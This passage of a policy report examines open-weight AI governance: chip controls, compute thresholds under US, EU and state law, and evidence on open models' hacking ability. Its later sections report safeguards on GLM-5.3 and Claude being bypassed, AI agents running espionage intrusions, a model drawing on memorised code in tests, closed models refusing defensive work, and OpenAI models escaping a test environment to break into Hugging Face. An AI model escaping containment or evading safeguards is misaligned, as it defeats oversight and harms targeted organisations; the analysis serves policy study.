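Both could be true, since a short-run shortage of computing power can push a country to build a stronger industry. The evidence for a shortage is fairly good. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia's annual output. He was defending his agency's policy, but Chinese executives have said similar things. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers' prices for chips and moved training to other countries, which they would have had little reason to do if domestic chips were plentiful and as good.

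Critics of the controls point to Nvidia's lost sales. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's 2025 share at about 55%, with Chinese suppliers at 41%. Huawei's Ascend 910C has become good enough for many commercial uses, though Tom's Hardware still rates it below Nvidia's chips. The money that used to go to Nvidia now pays for Chinese engineers and factories, and programmers who once wrote only for Nvidia's software have a reason to learn Huawei's.

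Market share is imperfect evidence of growth in domestic production, because it also rises when imports fall. Some of the chips counted as Chinese also contained dies that TSMC had made, and foreign memory bought before the December 2024 rule. China's drive for its own chips began well before 2022. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Chinese companies had already seen the danger of relying on foreign suppliers when the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei.

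The controls most likely strengthened that drive, since they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The best evidence that the effect will last is that Beijing kept out most of the H200s it was offered, even though they were several times faster than the H20 and blocking them hurt its own AI companies. Selling older chips now may therefore do little to restore China's dependence on Nvidia.

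The controls on machines and memory matter more in the long term because they limit how many chips Chinese factories can make, regardless of demand. If Chinese output keeps growing after the stocks of foreign dies and memory run out, the critics' case will be much stronger than it is today, when it rests on market share.

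## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds and exemptions for open weights

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can buy. In October 2023 the United States began to decide which developers had to report to the government by how much computing power they used to train a single model. The European Union and several American states have since set their own compute thresholds, above which a rule applies. None of these rules bans open release outright, but an open licence exempts a developer from some duties in Europe and from none in California.

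### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

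Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed even the largest. Evo 2, a DNA model with published weights, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula gives a training compute of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the biological threshold.

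The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier, and running at half its maximum speed it would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days. The definition covered only machines in a single data centre. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would not have had to report them, although it would still have had to report a model trained across both with more than 10^26 operations.

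These rules required developers to report, but not to get permission before training or publishing anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. By then probably no finished model had crossed 10^26, so the main threshold was barely tested. Evo 2 came out a month after the revocation.

### What Europe excuses open models from

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main line at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. It also has duties for smaller models. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of such models to:

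- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for open models. A model qualifies if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely, and its provider publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Foreign providers of qualifying models also need not appoint a representative in the EU. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

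Many models described as open do not qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is not exempt if its licence limits use to research or withdraws permission from companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A provider that charges for access also loses the exemption.

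The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption stops here because publishing a model's architecture and weights gives other developers much of the information that the lifted duties would provide, but does not reduce the risk that somebody uses the model in an attack. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models headed for open release, because safeguards are harder to impose afterwards.

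The worked example of a 100-billion-parameter model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just below the European threshold and would keep the exemption under a suitable licence. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have to meet all the duties under any licence. A more efficient model can stay well below the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 does. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat on many of DeepSeek's own tests.

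Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

During the first year the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, including by accessing the source code. It can order a provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama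 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is strong for closed models, but nobody can recall open weights, so the Commission has most influence over an open model before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on telling later users about the risks.

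### The American study of open weights

Biden's order left open what to do about models whose weights anyone can download. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and directed the Commerce Department to study the issue. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study and reported in July 2024.

NTIA's central test was marginal risk, which it defined as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. It applied the same comparison to benefits. If an open model explains how to grow a bacterium only as well as a library textbook does, its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the explanation is dangerous in the wrong hands. Publishing the weights adds marginal risk if the model also corrects a beginner's mistakes, which a textbook cannot do, and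 a closed model would refuse to help.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to watch for specific signs of danger. Officials would collect evidence on what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones, compare the results with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks had become large enough to need a different policy. The gap matters because a long one gives officials time to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before anyone can download something similar.

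The test helps avoid blaming a model for information that is already available elsewhere. But when regulators apply it to successive releases, each published model becomes part of the comparison for the next. Ten releases could each add little risk over the one before, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the comparison at a particular date, but it may then restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

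Monitoring also depends on warning signs appearing in time. Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, since a dangerous model may be on thousands of computers before anyone notices the danger. They would base a model's openness on a risk assessment before release, with tighter access for more dangerous models. This is safer than NTIA's advice if the danger arrives suddenly, but it may restrict models unnecessarily if the danger never arrives, and it requires tests good enough to justify holding a model back.

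### ECCN 4E091, a control on unpublished weights

In January 2025 the United States introduced controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set country caps on chips. The rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the American control list. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), this entry covered the learned parameters of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, including training after the main phase. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere. The government would normally have approved applications for close allies of the United States and refused the rest.

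The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, explained that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It therefore wanted the most advanced American weights stored abroad only under strict security. Under its rule, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data centres had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast information could leave through any connection. Any connection fast enough to extract the whole model within six months had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface. Extracting a 200-gigabyte file in six months would take a speed of about 13 kilobytes a second.

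The control also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a Polish company had trained a large enough closed model in Warsaw on controlled American chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. It could still have sold the model's answers over the network without a licence, so a Brazilian company could have paid to use the model.

None of this applied to published weights, which fall under the exemption for published information. BIS cited NTIA's report when it confirmed that open-weight models would need no licence. A developer that could not get permission to send its weights to one partner in Brazil could still lawfully publish them for everyone, including that partner. The rule makes sense as a way to protect secrets, since a developer with valuable weights seldom wants to give them away, but it could not stop a dangerous ability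 from spreading if the developer chose to publish.

BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model, according to National Law Review. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would have become exempt. Requiring a license to export a closed model achieves little when a foreign buyer can download an open one that is as good.

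A related provision also exempted closed models built on open ones, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The fixed figure applied as long as that open model had used less than 10^26 operations. If it had used 3 × 10^26, the limit would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25.

This design was weak because it compared models by compute rather than capability. An inefficiently trained open model could have exempted a much better closed model from control. Meanwhile, efficient open models such as DeepSeek-V3 could nearly catch up with the frontier without changing the threshold.

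Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The entry stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal in November 2026. Because it was never enforced, nobody knows whether exporters could have worked out which closed models were no more advanced than the best open one.

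The industry has since organised against stricter rules. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes a 2026 letter in which 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google, which keep their leading models closed, signed soon afterwards. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people need to run the models they download.

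### State laws in California and New York

California first tried to go beyond reporting requirements. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those it covered. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold.

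New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
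| Company revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The main duty in both states is to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California also requires developers, even those below the revenue line, to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. Neither state requires a licence before release. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked an open release, but the final law dropped that ban.

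California's law does not exempt open releases. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits publishing weights for download. A person who fine-tunes downloaded weights becomes a frontier developer only by using enough compute to meet the threshold. The duty to report incidents is less effective after an open release, because the publisher cannot monitor misuse as a closed provider can.

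The revenue threshold exempts small companies and universities from the heavier paperwork. But a well-funded laboratory with few sales also would not need a safety plan to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even the compute threshold leaves out some prominent open models, since Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38% of that compute and DeepSeek-V3 with about 3%.

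### How efficiency erodes a fixed line

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, and that ability takes C₀ operations when lawmakers draw the line, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

With g = 3, the low end of the range of estimates that *The Closing Window* cites, an ability that first appears at exactly 10^26 slips under the line like this:

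| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | A model at 10^26 matches an original run of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

After about 25 months, the compute needed for the ability would also fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25. By December 2026, a little over three years after Biden's order, it would drop to about 3 × 10^24, less than the worked example used. At the high end of the range, a factor of 60 a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take under seven months.

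The arithmetic assumes that every developer gains equally, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and accounted for only a small part of the gains that earlier work had estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, so progress for small models had been much slower than researchers had assumed. If that pattern continues, people with few chips will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

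A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because the largest developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. A regulator that expected to examine a dozen models would have far more work, and it would still miss models below the threshold that had the abilities it was first worried about.

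A regulator has to raise a compute threshold to follow the most advanced developers but lower it to monitor a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Each time a regulator lowers the threshold, it covers more small companies and university laboratories.

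### Computing power that the threshold misses

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute people use to run a model. Suppose someone gives the example model a hard problem, has it write 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and keeps the best. This takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100 running at half its peak speed.

Ranking models by training compute can also place a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

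The European and Californian laws count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they take place, so splitting a training run between sites does not exempt it. Splitting does make the run harder to detect, because no single building needs to draw an unusual amount of power. The largest runs split across the ordinary internet are still small. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model of 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and one two-hundredth of the American ones. A developer who evaded the laws this way would currently end up with a model well behind the best published weights, which anyone can download.

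### What defenders of thresholds reply

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits but say a threshold is only a first filter. Without one, a government would have to test thousands of models to find the few that matter.

The laws also provide ways to correct their thresholds. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and it can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as the model's abilities or number of users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. These powers are a good answer to the criticism that the thresholds are rigid, provided officials use them quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

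Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a stronger reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better algorithms help all developers, and those with the most chips can use the gain to build more capable models. The largest developers are therefore likely to discover a dangerous ability before smaller ones reach it. A rule that covers only the largest developers can still give a government early warning and some time to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or tightening checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

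That delay depends on the leading developers keeping their weights closed. If one of them publishes its weights, everyone else gets the ability without waiting for algorithms to improve, and the thresholds cover little of what people do next. Someone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B and retrained it with 1% of its original compute would use 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s. That would normally be too little to make them a provider under the Commission's guidelines or a frontier developer in California.

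## 2023 to 2026: what tests and field cases show about released weights

People outside the large developers have been running and retraining leading open models since early 2023. Researchers have compared these models with closed ones, tested released weights in laboratories and investigated real attacks. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, because researchers can test it safely on simulated networks. Models' ability to help with biological weapons is much harder to test, and there is less public evidence about it.

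### From LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make a passable chatbot, Alpaca, by fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

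The LLaMA leak showed how quickly a limited release can become public, and Alpaca showed that a small team could adapt the weights cheaply. Neither was good evidence about dangerous abilities, because LLaMA was well behind the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

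The next gap between a closed model and an open rival was shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and four months later DeepSeek published R1. The same analysis calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Security Affairs linked R1's release to a sharp fall in American share prices.

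After LLaMA, the argument was mainly about whether American companies should publish weights. R1 came from a Chinese company working under American chip controls, so a rule binding only American developers would no longer cover all the leading open models. R1's practical effect was probably smaller than the reaction to it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but the paper usefully contrasts R1 with two Chinese models of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which it describes as capable of much of the programming work that developers of closed models sell.

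### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and calculated:

lag = that day − the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it

Open models took an average of four months to catch up. Because test scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous test. When they required a higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

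Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but both scores have margins of error of several points.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index doesn't include those models.

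*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The network described in most detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

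| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In 2025 the same institute measured gaps of six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so a model that gets through one might fail against a well-run company. However, the results may understate what the open models can do, because the testers did not tune them for the tasks, which a determined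 attacker might do.

US government tests give a similar but less consistent picture. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model six months older on general ability and to one four months older on hacking.

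Estimates of the lag can differ even for the same model. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, lagged by about four months on hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A government that needs a planning figure could reasonably assume four to eight months, and should give little weight to a change of a month or two.

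The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not show how much harm an ability will do once it is public. A lag measured on hacking also may not hold for biology.

Like DeepSeek-V3, several newer open models were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's largest open model, gpt-oss-120b, each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

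### Tests before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after delaying it for additional safety tests. Ordinary tests check how a model behaves as its developer made it, but someone with the weights can alter the model. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested it. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not add substantially to the danger.

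This kind of test is the most relevant to a decision about release because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights, but its results depend on how hard the developer tries. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged the results by its own standards without outside oversight, and that the comparison with existing models shifts as new ones are released. NTIA's marginal-risk test has the same problem of a shifting baseline. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

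Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Two weeks is long enough to warn some software makers about specific flaws, but much too short for most organisations to improve their defences.

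### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

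Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, compared Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking to date, so the evidence of its hacking ability does not come from Anthropic alone.

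A third test concerned the period between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for six recent releases of the Firefox web browser. The model turned published fixes into working attacks for all six, at about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, so the added risk is that such attacks now take less money and skill. The fixes pointed to the flaws, so the test does not show that the model could have found them unaided. Software makers could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

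Irregular also found that memorisation can make such tests misleading. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recalling the original code can help it notice a planted change. A model that succeeds this way may do worse on private software it has never seen. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so memorisation makes absolute scores less reliable but does not necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models.

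### How long safeguards last

Anyone with a model's weights can usually undo its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. They cite a study in which harmless-looking retraining made models less safe, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

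Attackers often don't need to alter the weights. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own tests, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This comparison is limited because attackers can look for other techniques, but the developer of a closed model can respond to each new one and ban the account that used it.

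Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights by making them resistant to retraining or by erasing dangerous knowledge after training. Critics object that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail under attack. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the methods. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover.

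By November 2026 some Chinese developers were reducing their models' hacking abilities before release. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had done this with Hy4 and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of such technology. They suggest that the companies had little confidence that refusals would protect open-weight models from misuse.

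### What open weights added to real attacks

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, describes the largest known case. It identifies the attackers as Vapor Panda, a hacking group that CrowdStrike links to China. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. It used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan an intrusion, run commands and divide the work among several AI agents. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese.

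The evidence is unusually detailed because the attackers' server at times exposed its files and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike confirmed the group's activity after break-ins at nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press account it summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

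AI agents made the attackers faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That figure compares agents with manual work, not open models with closed ones. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the documentation suggests that ARTEX can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The published accounts do not establish whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid for an online service. If the group used DeepSeek's service, the company could have cut off its access, as any closed provider could.

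Price probably mattered little. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates AISI reported for its network tests, that would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus. Even the higher figure is small for an espionage group. Weaker safeguards and less risk of losing an account are more plausible attractions, although neither is proven.

Another case is more direct evidence that refusals matter. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a lone hacker who attacked computer systems with DeepSeek after Western AI services had refused the tasks. If that is right, a less guarded model let him carry out tasks that the others had refused. However, the account is an AI-generated summary of press reports, and he too may have used DeepSeek's online service rather than its released weights.

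Attackers also use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED report on four groups active between May and August 2026. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised testing. Because the groups had access to both closed and open models, it is hard to argue that open weights made these attacks possible.

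The wider statistics are weaker evidence. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. According to OODA Loop, TeamT5's researchers could not always identify which model the groups had used. The increase may also have other causes, such as new orders from a government.

None of these accounts shows that open weights added to the harm. An investigator would need to establish both that the attackers ran or altered the weights themselves and that closed models would have refused their requests or exposed them. The accounts also do not show that open weights added nothing, because a careful attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. Investigators saw the inner workings of the Vapor Panda campaign and the four earlier groups only because the attackers had left their servers exposed.

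ARTEX shows how little a publisher can do after release. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies continued to circulate.

### Distillation

An ability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Alpaca was an early, simple case. In a larger one, DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If a developer distils a closed model and publishes the resulting weights, anyone can download some of the closed model's abilities and use them without the original provider's monitoring.

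American companies and officials allege that Chinese developers secretly distill American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

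At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the worked example. Distillation on that scale could not replace the main phase of training, but it could still be valuable afterwards, when developers use relatively few good examples to teach a model to reason, write programs or use tools. Such examples are expensive to produce by hand.

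DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025, during the scientific review of its paper on R1. It denied training R1 by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged training its base model on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI. Such training could plausibly explain some resemblance between models, so resemblance alone is weak proof of deliberate copying.

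Distillation is well established, and DeepSeek's own smaller models are public proof that it works. The alleged scale of the copying is harder to confirm, because the main evidence is in the accusers' account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It is also uncertain how much the copying helped. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect is overstated and that distillation is becoming less important as training methods change.

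Even a modest effect would weaken controls on inputs. A developer can buy a closed model's answers over the internet without imported chips or leaked weights, and the former American control on closed weights did not cover those answers. The model's provider can limit suspicious accounts, but it has to distinguish a competitor from a large customer asking similar questions.

### What users gain

The same July brought the clearest example of open weights helping a defender. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company. Uren quotes the company as saying the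 model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stopped one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a skilled company can benefit, but little evidence about organisations with few security staff.

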